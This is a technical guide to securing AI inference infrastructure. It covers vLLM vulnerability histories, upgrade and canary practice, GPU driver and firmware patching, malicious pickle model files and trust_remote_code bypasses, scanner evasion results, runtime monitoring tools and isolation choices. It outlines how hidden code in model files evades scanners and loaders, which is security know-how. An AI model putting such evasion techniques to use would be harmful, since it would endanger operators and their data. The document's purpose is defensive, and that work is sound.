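### The fixes that followed

An operator who installed 0.14.1 in February and no later patches would have been exposed to every other problem in this table by mid-August.

| Published in 2026 | Entry | What could happen | Fixed in vLLM version |
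|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | CVE-2026-22778 | An attacker runs code through a malicious video | 0.14.1 |
| 9 March | CVE-2026-25960 | An attacker makes the server fetch internal addresses | 0.17.0 |
| 22 June | CVE-2026-48746 | Strangers use the service without its API key | 0.22.0 |
| 13 July | PYSEC-2026-3408 | An error message gives away a memory address | Later than 0.23.0 |
| 13 August | CVE-2026-73558 | A user receives another user's answer | 0.27.0 |

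The July entry is a recurrence of the February leak. The original fix was a function that removes memory addresses from error messages, and the developers applied it to the part of vLLM that handles requests in OpenAI's format. Six days later they added a part that handles requests in Anthropic's format, without the function. By 26 May the function was missing from five places, including the code for live speech. OSV rates this leak at only 5.3, presumably because an address alone doesn't let anyone run code, but it would still help an attacker exploit the next memory flaw.

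Debian's *CVE-2026-73555* describes another gap in the function, which removed only memory addresses. Error messages in versions before 0.26.0 could therefore still reveal file paths and the name of the account running the server.

In the March case, an earlier fix had added a check on the web addresses that users supply. OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) explains that the check read the address with one library and vLLM then fetched it with another, and the two libraries could interpret the same address as pointing to different machines. In January, GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) reported that the fix for a 2025 flaw had only switched the affected feature off by default, so anyone who switched it on was still vulnerable. The developers added further protection in version 0.13.0, but a later advisory reported a way around that too.

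These repeats are common in vLLM. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* contains more than three dozen entries for 2026, and several describe a fix that covered one path through the code and missed a similar one. For example, a limit on the length of decoded audio protected the transcription service but not audio sent in a chat. The number of entries may reflect the program's size and the many people now checking it, rather than carelessness by its developers. Operators need an upgrade routine they can repeat every few weeks.

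The June flaw also shows the value of a second layer of protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* records that vLLM versions from 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0 could answer requests that lacked the operator's API key. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50144* notes that servers behind a standards-conforming web server, such as nginx, were not affected. Operators who had put nginx in front of vLLM for other reasons were therefore protected even before the flaw was disclosed.

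### What an upgrade can break

Operators have good reasons to be nervous about upgrading this often. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that 1,918 changes were merged into vLLM in June 2026, or 64 a day. An operator who wants one security fix may get hundreds of other changes with it. Version 0.20.0 alone contained 752 changes, according to vLLM's release notes.

That release also moved to PyTorch 2.11, version 5 of the Transformers model library and, by default, version 13 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*, CUDA 13 needs a GPU driver from branch 580 or later, whereas CUDA 12 runs on drivers from 525 upward. The new inference server may therefore fail to start on machines with driver 535. The API key fix came after this change, in 0.22.0, so installing it could also mean updating the driver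 on every machine.

Operators can sometimes delay a driver update. The vLLM developers describe how to install 0.20.0 for CUDA 12.9, and NVIDIA offers a compatibility package for some combinations of driver and CUDA version. But old driver branches eventually lose support. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives June 2026 as the end of life for branch 535 and June 2028 for branch 580. An operator still on 535 shouldn't count on fixes for new driver flaws. Newer drivers can run programs built for older CUDA versions, so updating the driver before the inference server is safer.

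Updates can also change settings. vLLM 0.13.0 renamed some options and moved others from environment variables to the command that starts the server. After such a change, an existing script may fail, or the server may start without a setting that the operator thinks is on. Version 0.20.0 changed how the server accounts for GPU memory at startup and removed a metric that some operators' dashboards may have used. Version 0.22.0 switched one family of Qwen models to a different internal engine by default.

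The model can also give different answers after an upgrade, even with the same weights. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU does billions of such sums, and a new version of the software may group the additions differently to save time.

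Most of these differences are tiny, but a language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects later ones. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the two answers then diverge. Different wording therefore doesn't prove that the upgrade went wrong, but real errors also happen. The notes for 0.20.0 include fixes for out-of-date tokens that reduced accuracy, a drop in one DeepSeek model's accuracy and a fault that made a Gemma model repeat itself.

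### Replacing an inference server

The operator builds a new container image (the packaged copy from which containers start) instead of updating the program inside a running container. Each component in the image should have an exact version number. The operator then compares the image with the component inventory to check that bundled parts, such as OpenCV, have changed as expected. The operator keeps the old image and its settings in storage.

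The operator then runs the new image on a machine that serves no users, sends it a fixed set of requests, and compares the results with those from the old version. A few hundred real requests, with personal details removed, are a reasonable start. They should include long documents, images if the service accepts them, and tasks with known answers. The operator measures the wait for the first word, words per second under load, and memory use. Scoring the answers for quality makes more sense than checking that they match word for word. A hospital, for example, might test whether each summary still contains the patient's medicines and doses.

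The vLLM project checks speed and accuracy before a release, as Luu describes, but it supports more than 1,000 model designs and more than 600 types of accelerator chip. That makes over 600,000 possible pairs, not counting differences in settings, so an operator can't assume that anyone has tested its particular combination.

Next, the operator sends a small share of real traffic to the new version, a step that engineers call a canary release. The share determines how quickly rare faults show up. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

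1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a service with 100,000 requests a day, a 1% share is 1,000 requests, with a 63% chance of seeing the fault on the first day. A 5% share is 5,000 requests, which raises the chance to 99%.

While the canary runs, the other 95% of requests still go to vulnerable servers, and an attacker can keep sending requests until one reaches a vulnerable server. So the canary phase tests the upgrade but provides almost no protection. For an urgent flaw, the phase might last an hour instead of several days, with the compensating measure still in place.

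If the new version does well, the operator increases its share of requests in steps, perhaps to 25% and then to 100%. Each old server stops taking new requests and finishes those it has before it shuts down. The operator needs some spare GPUs for this, because old and new copies run side by side for a while.

It helps to decide before the upgrade what would trigger a rollback, such as twice the usual error rate. A rollback should take minutes, but it brings back the flaw, so the compensating measure has to stay on until the operator is confident that no rollback will be needed. If an operator switched video back on at the start of the canary phase and then rolled back, the vulnerable version would be running again, this time with video enabled.

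The last step is to confirm that no old copies are still running. Replacing a file on disk does not change a program that has already loaded it into memory, so the operator has to restart every server. Old versions can also remain in the template used to start extra servers at busy times, at a backup site or on a researcher's spare machine. Checking the version on each running server is more reliable than reading the installation records, and the operator should then test whether the flaw is still there.

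### Updating drivers and hypervisors

A machine must have no jobs running before an administrator replaces its GPU driver. On a cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to machines, and the administrator sets it to send no new jobs to that machine. Existing jobs either finish or save their state and restart elsewhere. Waiting for them to finish is less disruptive, but one job with three days left to run delays the patch by three days.

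Moving work off a hypervisor is harder because the work belongs to customers. The provider can often move a running virtual machine to another server, but this is more difficult when the virtual machine uses a GPU directly, so its owner may have to accept a shutdown. Where customers share GPUs, the driver inside each virtual machine also has to be compatible with the manager on the hypervisor, so the provider has to plan the two updates together.

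Once the machine is empty, the administrator installs the update and reboots. Installing all pending updates in the same session, including kernel and firmware updates, saves time.

Before returning the machine to service, the administrator should check that the new driver version is running and all the GPUs are present, then run a test calculation on each GPU and measure the machine's connection to other machines. A machine that fails stays out of service. On a training cluster, a slow machine should stay out too, because the machines in a large job run in step and one slow machine delays them all.

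### Meta's maintenance trains

Meta (2024) has described how it installs updates on one of the world's largest sets of training machines. At the time, it had dozens of AI clusters, ran thousands of training jobs a day and planned to reach 600,000 GPUs within a year. It updated about 50 components through more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation, which caused thousands of disruptive tasks on AI machines every day.

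Meta takes a small group of servers out of service, installs every update that applies to them, returns them and moves on to the next group. It calls this a maintenance train. The other groups stay available, so teams know how much computing capacity they can count on. Each train picks up any new updates and reaches every machine within a guaranteed period. Meta doesn't say how long that period is, which makes it harder to judge how quickly a security fix reaches the last machine.

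Smaller groups need less spare capacity to cover for them, but they cause more interruptions, because a job is interrupted each time the train reaches one of the groups running it. Meta worked with its AI teams on the best group size and reports that this significantly reduced the cost of maintenance on AI machines.

Meta lets machines in the same cluster run different versions of low-level software while an update rolls out, if the component takes hours to install or needs a reboot. The software packaged with a job, including the CUDA library, is always the same on every machine in that job. This approach made upgrades easier to spread out, but Meta says it took a lot of development and careful testing of the lower layers.

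OpsPlanner, a scheduling system that handles a million operations a day, keeps overlapping updates from conflicting and checks that a machine has the right ones before it returns to service. Trains stop automatically if they use up the spare capacity, and the system withdraws updates that keep failing. Meta can run emergency trains for urgent fixes. In a later talk, @Scale's *Maintaining Large Scale AI Capacity @Meta*, Meta's engineers counted nearly a hundred AI clusters and said health checks developed with NVIDIA let them install critical upgrades continuously.

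These accounts come from Meta itself, which has its own engineers for all of this work, unlike a typical hospital. Still, a smaller operator can copy the basic method with a list of machines and a scheduler. It may even find updates easier, since Meta notes that smaller sites can often update a whole cluster in a single session.

### What it costs to patch 512 machines

In an example with invented figures, a cluster of 512 machines with 8 GPUs each, 4,096 GPUs in all, runs many small jobs. The operator updates 25 machines at a time, and each batch takes 1.5 hours to update, reboot and test.

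512 ÷ 25 = 20.48, so the work takes 21 batches

21 × 1.5 hours = 31.5 hours

512 machines × 8 GPUs × 1.5 hours = 6,144 GPU-hours lost

About 5% of the cluster is out of service at any moment. At $2 per GPU-hour, the lost time is worth about $12,300. This loss doesn't depend on the batch size, because every machine is out for 1.5 hours regardless. Patching 50 machines at a time would take 11 batches and 16.5 hours, and would still lose 6,144 GPU-hours. An operator with enough spare capacity can therefore halve the time until the last machine is patched without losing more GPU-hours.

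Now suppose a single training run uses all 512 machines. It can't continue with 25 missing, so it has to save its state and stop. Saving might take 15 minutes, and reloading and restarting another 30.

| Work on the cluster | Method | Time the run is stopped | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small jobs | 25 machines at a time | Not applicable | 6,144 |
| One large run | All machines at once | 2.25 hours | 9,216 |
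| One large run, no spare machines | 25 machines at a time | 32.25 hours | 132,096 |

Updating in small batches is the cautious choice for small jobs, but when one run fills the cluster, it costs about fourteen times as much as stopping everything. Updating all the machines at once has risks too. If 1% of them fail to restart, the operator is five machines short and the run can't resume at full size. If the new driver is faulty, every machine will have it. A sensible operator first tests the update on a few spare machines of the same type for a day or two, and keeps enough spares to replace any that fail.

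The examples leave out the time needed to empty the machines and the work the large run loses if it stops without saving. An operator who knows a patch is coming can wait for the run's next scheduled save before stopping it.

### The AMI flaw and the slow route for firmware

Operators may have to wait weeks after a firmware fix exists before they can install it. AMI released its patch for the MegaRAC management controller flaw on 11 March 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* (2025), but each server maker had to build the patch into its own firmware. HPE was among the first to release an update, by 20 March. Lenovo appears to have taken until 17 April, 37 days after AMI's release, according to itwbennett's *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*, which quotes reporting by Network World.

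Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, the original disclosure, estimated that the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers. A search of the internet found roughly 1,000 exposed controllers that might be vulnerable. Keeping a controller off the internet lowered the severity score only from 10.0 to 9.6, because anyone on the same internal network could still attack it.

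Operators also had to work out which of their machines had the flaw. NetApp (2025) listed the affected MegaRAC versions as 12.x versions before 12.7 and 13.x versions before 13.5. Only some models in NetApp's StorageGRID line were affected, so operators couldn't tell from the product name alone.

Packaged software can be as slow. For example, a Red Hat product was added to the record of the vLLM video flaw almost five months late. For the API key flaw, NVD added Red Hat notices after 15 days.

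Eclypsium recommended that operators waiting for firmware keep management controllers off the internet, let only administrators connect to them, and watch for new accounts. It also warned that an attacker who controls one controller may be able to command the others on the same management network, for example by making every server reboot endlessly. In a training cluster, that could affect hundreds of machines. Operators with no fix available could also stop using the product, which CISA required federal agencies in that position to do, according to NIST's record.

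The firmware update requires downtime, so it makes sense to do it in the same visit as a driver update. Starting with one machine of each model limits the risk, because an update that fails halfway can leave a server unable to start. The administrator should also look for unfamiliar accounts on the controller, because the flaw let attackers create administrator accounts and patching it doesn't necessarily delete them. New servers need the same steps before they join the cluster, since they almost always arrive with old firmware.

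The AMI flaw resembled a login bypass that AMI had patched in 2023. Eclypsium confirmed that the earlier patch had fixed the original problem but couldn't tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or some other change. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that in June 2025 the flaw became the first in a management controller to enter CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. An operator who patched in 2023 and then stopped monitoring these controllers would have missed the new flaw.

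### Patching at once or testing first

The reason to patch at once is that attackers can be as quick as they were with LMDeploy and Langflow, when a two-day test would have finished too late. But upgrades do break things, and a chatbot that gives the wrong dose may do more harm than one that is briefly vulnerable, so there is also a case for testing first.

Rough cost estimates can help an operator decide whether to test an upgrade before installing it. The expected cost of waiting for the test is the chance of a break-in during that time, calculated as before from the attack rate and the delay, multiplied by the cost of a break-in. The expected cost of skipping the test is the chance that the upgrade fails, multiplied by the cost of that failure. Suppose a break-in would cost $1 million, and an untested upgrade has a 10% chance of causing a $40,000 outage. Skipping the test then costs $4,000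 on average. At 0.05 successful attacks a day, a two-day test has an expected cost of about $95,000, so the operator should patch immediately. If a compensating measure cuts the attack rate to a hundredth of that, the expected cost of the test falls to about $1,000, so the operator should test first. The two costs are equal at about one successful attack every 500 days.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the gap between $95,000 and $1,000 is so wide that rough guesses are often enough. The gap also suggests that a good compensating measure matters more than slightly faster testing. For the vLLM video flaw, operators of public servers that needed video had no such measure and should have upgraded the same day, after at most an hour of testing. Operators who didn't need video could disable it and take the week to test before upgrading.

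Larger upgrades are also riskier. Moving vLLM from 0.14.0 to 0.14.1 is much less risky than moving from 0.11 to 0.14.1, which brings in the settings renamed in 0.13.0 and, according to vLLM's notes for 0.12.0, a new version of PyTorch. Operators who upgrade regularly therefore have less to test when an urgent fix arrives than those who skip upgrades for the sake of stability.

Testing first makes more sense for many driver and firmware flaws, because a bad update can disable a whole cluster and attackers often need an account. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed ten flaws in its DGX Spark firmware and in Unified Fabric Manager, the software that manages the fast network between GPU machines. The most severe scored 8.8, but an attacker had to be logged in to use it. Son (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Security Updates Fix UFM and DGX Spark Flaws* that there were no known attacks and no public attack code,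 yet urged administrators to install the updates immediately. That advice seems too strong for a network manager that only a few trusted administrators can reach. A faulty update could cut off every machine in the cluster, so testing it on a spare system for a few days would be worth the delay.

A driver flaw is more urgent on a machine that runs programs from many untrusted users, even if the severity score is the same. A cloud provider that rents out shared GPUs should begin clearing jobs off its machines to install the new driver as soon as it has passed a short test. A laboratory whose cluster runs one team's training job, with no outside users or untrusted code, can reasonably wait for the next scheduled checkpoint.

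## Loading model files without running an attacker's code

A laboratory that downloads models may be running untrusted code without knowing it. A program hidden in a model file can run before the model answers any requests, with all the access the loading software has.

Malicious uploads can spread quickly. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a 2026 repository on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, that reached the top of the trending list and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It carried a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The download count doesn't show how many people lost anything, because victims also had to run a script by hand, a step that isn't needed when a model file runs code on loading.

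### How a model file can be a program

Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. For a table of weights, the instructions might be to find the function that creates tables and call it with the stored numbers. The file names the function, and plain pickle doesn't limit it to functions that build tables. An attacker can name one that runs operating system commands, and the loader will call it. PyTorch files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin commonly use pickle.

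Code can also come in separate files alongside the weights. If a model's design is too new for the standard libraries, its developers may put Python files in the repository for the loader to download and run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Refusing all such code would therefore rule out few models, but 64.4% of those models generate text, so an operator may lose some it wants.

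The file format determines much of the risk. Most of this comparison comes from *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025).

| Format | What the file holds | Can it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Weights only | Not by design |
| Pickle | Weights and rebuilding instructions | Yes, unless the loader restricts it |
| .keras | Weights, a description of the model and sometimes Python code | Keras's "safe mode" is meant to prevent it |
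| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph limited to predefined operations | The limited set of operations is meant to prevent it |

### Files that hold only numbers

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle for sharing weights. A file has a short header in JSON, a plain text format for data, followed by the raw numbers. The header gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and a loader can reject a file if a block is the wrong size. For example, a block of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each should occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. No part of the format names a function to call. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the header can't exceed 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from using up the machine's memory. The format moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's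 *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), so it is now more a shared standard than one company's project.

Operators should use safetensors by default, but it covers only the weights. The loader also needs a description of how the layers fit together, which comes from installed software, a configuration file or code in the repository. Even if all of a repository's weights are in safetensors, an attacker can still use its other files to attack the machine.

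Formats that describe a whole model as data can still let an attacker run code. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loaders that claimed to be secure. Each flaw let a model run code, and some bypassed Keras's safe mode. Their survey of practitioners also found that security-oriented names and documentation made people trust such settings more than was warranted.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

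Many older models exist only as pickle files. PyTorch has a restricted loader for these, controlled by the `weights_only` setting, which is on by default in recent versions. The loader accepts tensors, simple values and a short list of approved functions, and rejects everything else.

A serious flaw in this loader, CVE-2025-32434, came to light in April 2025. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records that PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier could run an attacker's commands even with the restriction on. The flaw has a CVSS version 3 score of 9.8, and PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed it. Zhou and Song, the two engineers who found it, explain in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) that the restricted loader still accepted TorchScript, PyTorch's format for saving a model as a program, so the restriction on pickle did little to protect against a malicious TorchScript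 file.

Zhou found another flaw in the same loader nine months later. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malicious file could corrupt memory and perhaps run code, and gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version. The entry lists the package as "pytorch", but Python's package index distributes PyTorch as "torch", so a scanner that matches names exactly could miss the flaw.

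The restricted loader also rejects some harmless models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that in one earlier test the loader blocked 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face. Some popular providers tell users to turn the restriction off. An operator given that instruction should look for a safetensors version or choose another model, because turning off the restriction removes the only limit on what the pickle file can call.

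### Refusing code from the repository

vLLM and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, both have a setting called `trust_remote_code`. When it is off, which is the default, they should not run Python files from a model's repository. Operators should leave it off, but vLLM has repeatedly run such files even with the setting off.

In CVE-2026-22807, vLLM ran Python files named in a model's configuration without checking the setting. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that this happened as the server started, so an attacker could run code without access to the running service if the operator loaded a malicious model.

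CVE-2026-4944 was simpler. Two files in vLLM, one for the Nemotron VL family of models and one for Kimi K2.5, hard-coded the setting to "allow", overriding the operator's choice. Avoiding those two families isn't a complete defence, because vLLM reads a model's family from the repository's own configuration file.

Two records for this flaw list different vulnerable versions. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), an entry in the company's bug tracker, names only version 0.14.1. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes the same two files under another number, CVE-2026-27893, and lists every version from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1. An operator on 0.16.0 who read only the first record could have concluded that the server was safe. The second record gives the more useful range and also notes that two earlier fixes had failed to remove the flaw.

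In CVE-2026-41523, vLLM relied on a security check that Python can remove. The check was an `assert`, a statement programmers use to catch their own mistakes, and Python's optimised mode removes every such statement to save time. It was there to make sure that a function named in a model's configuration came from PyTorch's own set. According to NVD, versions before 0.22.0 could run an attacker's code in optimised mode. Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the full advisory, adds that the model also had to be one that scores or classifies text. The suggested fix was an ordinary check that Python never removes. The advisory also warns that about 20 places in vLLM look up names with the same function, which does no checking of its own.

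Transformers had a similar flaw in versions from 4.56.0 up to but not including 5.3.0. If the optional kernels package was installed, a line in a model's configuration could make the library download and run code from a different repository. Pluto Security reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, was open for about six months, and that vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw, in Transformers 5.2.0's support for the image-matching model LightGlue. The library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file, so an attacker could mark their own code as trusted.

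| CVE number | What failed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch's restricted loader | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch's restricted loader, again | Before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM didn't check the setting | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944 and CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM had the setting fixed to "allow" | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
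| CVE-2026-41523 | vLLM's check vanished in optimised mode | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers ran code from a second repository | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | 5.3.0 |

Red Hat's customer notice, *CVE-2026-4944*, advises loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories until an upgrade is possible. This is good advice for all six rows because each attack begins with a malicious model.

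### Pinning and signing

"Trusted" has to refer to particular files, because a repository's owner, or anyone who steals the owner's password, can replace its contents at any time. Hugging Face stores repositories in Git, which gives each saved version its own identifier. Pinning means requesting a version by its identifier instead of taking the latest one, so that later changes don't reach the operator until someone has reviewed them. The operator can also detect tampering in its own storage by comparing each file with the checksum in the component inventory whenever a server starts.

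A signature also ties the files to a publisher. The publisher calculates the checksums and signs the list with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list is genuine. This catches a file that someone altered on a download site or mirror. It doesn't show that the model is harmless, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, and a careless publisher can sign one by mistake.

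Both measures need to cover the whole repository. Most of the vLLM and Transformers flaws worked through the configuration file, so a checksum of the weights alone would have missed them. A pin also doesn't cover a second repository that the configuration points to. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-22807* recommends pinning configurations, reviewing them for references to custom code, and keeping models in storage that the server can read but not change.

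### What file scanners miss

Most model scanners read a file without running it and check the functions it references against a list. A scanner with a list of forbidden functions misses dangerous ones that nobody has added yet. A list of permitted functions is stricter, but it also flags harmless but unusual models.

Pradhan and colleagues measured both problems. They put malicious code into 3,000 model files, using three new methods designed to evade scanners, and ran five checks on each file. The checks missed the code in 7,280 of the 15,000 tests (48.5%). They also ran the checks on 3,000 popular, presumably harmless models from Hugging Face.

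| Check | Malicious files caught, of 3,000 | False alarms, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling flagged every malicious file, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so its warnings are of very little use here. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged no files at all, so using both would not have helped. ModelTracer did best overall, and it is the only one of the five tools that loads the model and monitors it for suspicious behaviour.

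The researchers also uploaded samples to Hugging Face, which runs five scanners on uploads. None of them flagged the hardest type to detect, which depends on the victim installing a tampered Python package as well as the model. An operator should therefore treat instructions on a model page to install extra packages as instructions to run code.

These files were built to evade scanners, so the 48.5% figure is more useful as evidence of what a competent attacker could do next. It doesn't measure how often scanners miss the malicious models already in circulation.

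### Watching what a model does

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), the Milan group that found the flaws in "secure" loaders, extend the idea behind ModelTracer in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They observe that loading a model is routine work in which the framework reads files and sets aside memory. It doesn't need to connect to an unknown server or read the user's login keys, so such actions are suspicious however the attacker hid them in the file.

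Their tool, RE-MOAT, runs the model on Linux and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. It translates these into actions such as "read this file" or "start a program", and compares them with a list of actions that are normal for the model's framework at that stage, either loading the model or using it to answer a request. The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each type of action by hand. The lists contain only 27 different entries across PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow.

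The researchers finished the lists before testing any attacks, and turned off the frameworks' own protections so that the tests measured only RE-MOAT's protection. The tests covered eight disclosed flaws, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch.

- **Keras:** CVE-2024-3660, CVE-2025-1550, CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9905, CVE-2025-9906, CVE-2025-12058 and CVE-2025-49655
- **PyTorch:** CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in the restricted loader

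The researchers wrote 23 attacks that used these flaws to do things such as steal a file or gain remote access. They added four attacks using a Keras weakness that was not yet public, and four published attacks that misuse ordinary TensorFlow functions. RE-MOAT detected all 31. In their version of the PyTorch attack, the harmful code ran only when the model processed an input, so a test that stopped after loading would not have detected it.

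They then loaded 77,974 files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Nobody inspected the other 77,951 by hand, so this is good evidence that RE-MOAT raises few false alarms but little evidence of how many malicious files it misses. The test covered only loading and left out 10,815 files that needed extra libraries.

A comparison on 334 labelled pickle models is more informative about missed detections. Of these models, 80 were originally labelled malicious. The researchers relabelled 21 of those as harmless, mostly because their code only printed a message, which left 59.

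| Tool | False alarms, of 275 harmless models | Missed, of 59 malicious models | Missed under the original labels, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 17 | 38 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 21 |

RE-MOAT's miss rate is therefore 0% or 26%, depending on whether a file that runs harmless code counts as malicious. The researchers didn't count such files, which is reasonable for a tool that looks for damage, but an operator may well want to reject any model that runs unexpected code, even code that only prints "hello". The sample is also small. A tool that misses 5% of malicious models would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 59.

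ModelScan missed only 8.5% of the malicious models here, compared with all of those in the ShadowPickle test, probably because the attacks here were older. The 59 models had been public for some time, and scanner developers had updated their lists. An operator can expect a scanner to catch old attacks fairly well but should not count on it to catch new ones.

The slowdown was small, though the paper doesn't give it as a percentage. On a laptop without GPU computing, preparation took between 0.13 and 2.27 seconds and monitoring added an average of up to 3.22 seconds, depending on the framework and stage. The loading delay grows with file size, so a very large language model would take longer, but that is acceptable for a check that runs once before deployment. For constant monitoring of a live server, the researchers recommend a faster way of recording system calls.

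RE-MOAT has no defence against a model that detects the monitoring and delays its attack. The researchers know of no models that do this yet, but malware authors have used this technique for years, and attackers would have reason to copy it if this kind of testing became common.

### A loading procedure

A hospital that wants to try a new model for summarising letters could use the procedure below. Its checks work in different ways, so a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the next.

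1. **Choose the files.** Prefer safetensors from a publisher whose identity the hospital can confirm. Reject a model that needs repository code or extra packages, unless someone is willing to review that code as carefully as any other software.
2. **Download a pinned version** to a test machine that holds no passwords, keys or patient data. Verify the signature if there is one, and record a checksum for every file, including the configuration.
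3. **Scan the files.** A warning means that someone has to investigate. A clean result only allows the model to go on to the next step.
4. **Disconnect the test machine from the network and load the model.** Use patched software, with the restricted loader on, remote code off and Python's optimised mode off. Send the model some test requests as well, and record any attempt to start a program, open a connection or read unrelated files.
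5. **Convert a pickle file to safetensors** on that machine if no safetensors version exists. The weights could still be bad, but the new file has nowhere to store pickle's instructions.
6. **Copy the approved files to read-only storage** and erase the test machine. The live servers load models only from that storage, compare the checksums at each start, and have no route to the internet.
7. **Keep a record** of which software version loaded which model. When someone discloses another flaw in a loader, the hospital can then work out whether a suspicious model ever ran on a vulnerable version, which patching alone wouldn't reveal.

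If the hospital had followed these steps in January 2026 with a model that exploited CVE-2026-4372, refusing remote code would not have stopped the attack, and no patched version of Transformers existed yet. A pickle scanner would not have helped either, because the weights could be in safetensors. But the attack needed to download a second repository, which would have failed on a disconnected machine and left a connection attempt in the log. A stealthier attack might have included its code with the model and not run it during the test. The code would then have run on a live server that could read patients' letters but had no internet connection through which to send them.

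## Separating a running model from other users and from the network

Code hidden in a model can't send out private data, such as patients' letters, if the server has no outside network connection, but it might still reach other programs on the same machine. On a rented server, those programs may belong to other companies. Operators therefore separate a running model from other programs on the machine and from every part of the network it doesn't need.

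### What each method leaves shared

Separated programs on one machine still share something, and a flaw in the shared part can defeat the separation.

Ordinary containers share the kernel and the GPU driver. Linux gives each container its own set of files, processes and network connections, so someone who hijacks one inference server can't simply open files in another container. Containers barely slow programs down, because the programs run directly on the processor and call the kernel in the usual way.

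gVisor, an open-source program from Google, adds a filtering layer. It handles most of a container's system calls itself, without kernel privileges, and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Many kernel flaws then become unreachable, because the attacker's input never gets to the faulty code. Young, Zhu and colleagues measured the price in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019). Simple system calls took 2.2 times as long, and opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so the second figure is probably out of date.

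The effect on a language model should be much smaller, because most of its work happens on the GPU:

Slowdown = 1 + share of time spent on system calls × (slowdown of each call − 1)

If system calls take 2.2 times as long, a request that originally spent 1% of its time on them becomes 1.2% slower (1 + 0.01 × 1.2 = 1.012). A program that originally spent half its time on system calls would take 60% longer.

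gVisor helps less with the GPU driver. It can't do the driver's job itself, so it checks each command against a list and passes permitted ones to the real driver. That closes off rarely used functions but not the ones a model needs. gVisor's documentation tells users to keep the NVIDIA driver updated anyway.

Small virtual machines start almost as quickly as containers, and each has its own kernel. Amazon's Firecracker starts one in about an eighth of a second and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory, according to its developers' 2020 paper. Amazon designed Firecracker without GPU support, so Kata Containers is a more natural choice for models. It runs each container in a virtual machine and can give that machine a whole GPU. The GPU driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits a driver flaw takes over one customer's kernel and still has to get past the hypervisor.

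Walters, Younge and colleagues found in *GPU Passthrough Performance* (2014) that GPUs assigned to virtual machines ran at 98 to 100% of normal speed under KVM, a common hypervisor. Those GPUs are now very old, and the tests predate the fast links that join GPUs in modern training machines.

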